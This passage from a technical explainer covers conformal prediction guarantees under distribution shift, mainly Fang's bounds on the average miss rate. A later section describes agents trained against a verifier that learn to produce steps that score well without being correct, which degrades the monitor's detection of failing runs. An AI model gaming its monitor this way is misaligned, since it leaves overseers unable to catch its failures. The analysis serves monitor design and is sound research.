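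Some cases arrive before any detector can react to a shift. Fang proves that no method can guarantee coverage for those cases without returning useless sets. Suppose a forecaster must commit before noon to a range for noon electricity demand, and predicts 80 to 120 megawatts. An unforeseen shift could then push demand to 300 megawatts. Any method that gives bounded ranges is almost certain to miss under some possible shift.

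The same reasoning applies to questions with a fixed list of answers. Unless the prediction set contains every answer on the list, an unforeseen shift could make the true answer one that the set leaves out. Coverage therefore can't be guaranteed if the operator stops just after such a shift.

Fang instead bounds the average miss rate over all cases since the start. With probability at least 1−δ, this average stays at or below α at every stopping time, whatever shifts occur. The method builds on adaptive conformal inference, which lowers its target error rate after each miss and raises it slightly after each success. Fang adds an allowance for chance and a reserve large enough to cover one certain miss.

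Because of this reserve, the method has to start with uninformative sets. With a 10% target, the first nine sets must almost always include every possible value, since a miss at the fifth case, for example, would bring the average miss rate to at least 20%.

The average can also hide a long run of failures. If the miss rate has averaged 2% over 1,000 cases, the next 88 cases can all be certain misses without pushing the average above a 10% limit. Fang also offers a guarantee for the average over a recent window, which reveals such a run sooner. This guarantee makes the sets less efficient, and the loss doesn't disappear as more data arrives if the window length is fixed.

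Both versions need the true outcome of each case before the next case arrives. A power company learns the actual demand within the hour, but a service that stops reasoning early may never learn the right answer. The guarantee's stopping times also fall between cases, so it doesn't cover the choice of when to stop within one chain of thought.

### Agents trained against their monitor

An agent that learns from its monitor's signal changes the relationship between that signal and success. If a developer rewards an agent for high verifier scores, the agent may learn to do better work, or to write steps that score well whether or not they are correct. In both cases, its new runs are not exchangeable with the runs used for calibration.

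When deployed tasks differ from calibration tasks, a monitor's false alarm rate can improve even as it misses more failing runs. If successful and failing runs both score higher than they did in calibration, the monitor halts fewer of each. The false alarm guarantee only limits how often the monitor halts successful runs, so it doesn't cover the missed failures.

Recalibrating on runs from the trained agent restores the guarantee, but it does not restore the signal's ability to distinguish failures from successes. A new threshold can keep false alarms at 5% and still catch almost no failures. If the developer bounds missed failures instead, the new threshold may have to halt most successful runs too.

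The developer should therefore collect calibration runs after training and remeasure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Using separate verifiers for training and monitoring may help, but the two could share weaknesses that the agent has learned to exploit. Choosing the model version that triggers the fewest alarms creates a milder form of the same problem, because it favors versions whose failures the monitor can't detect.
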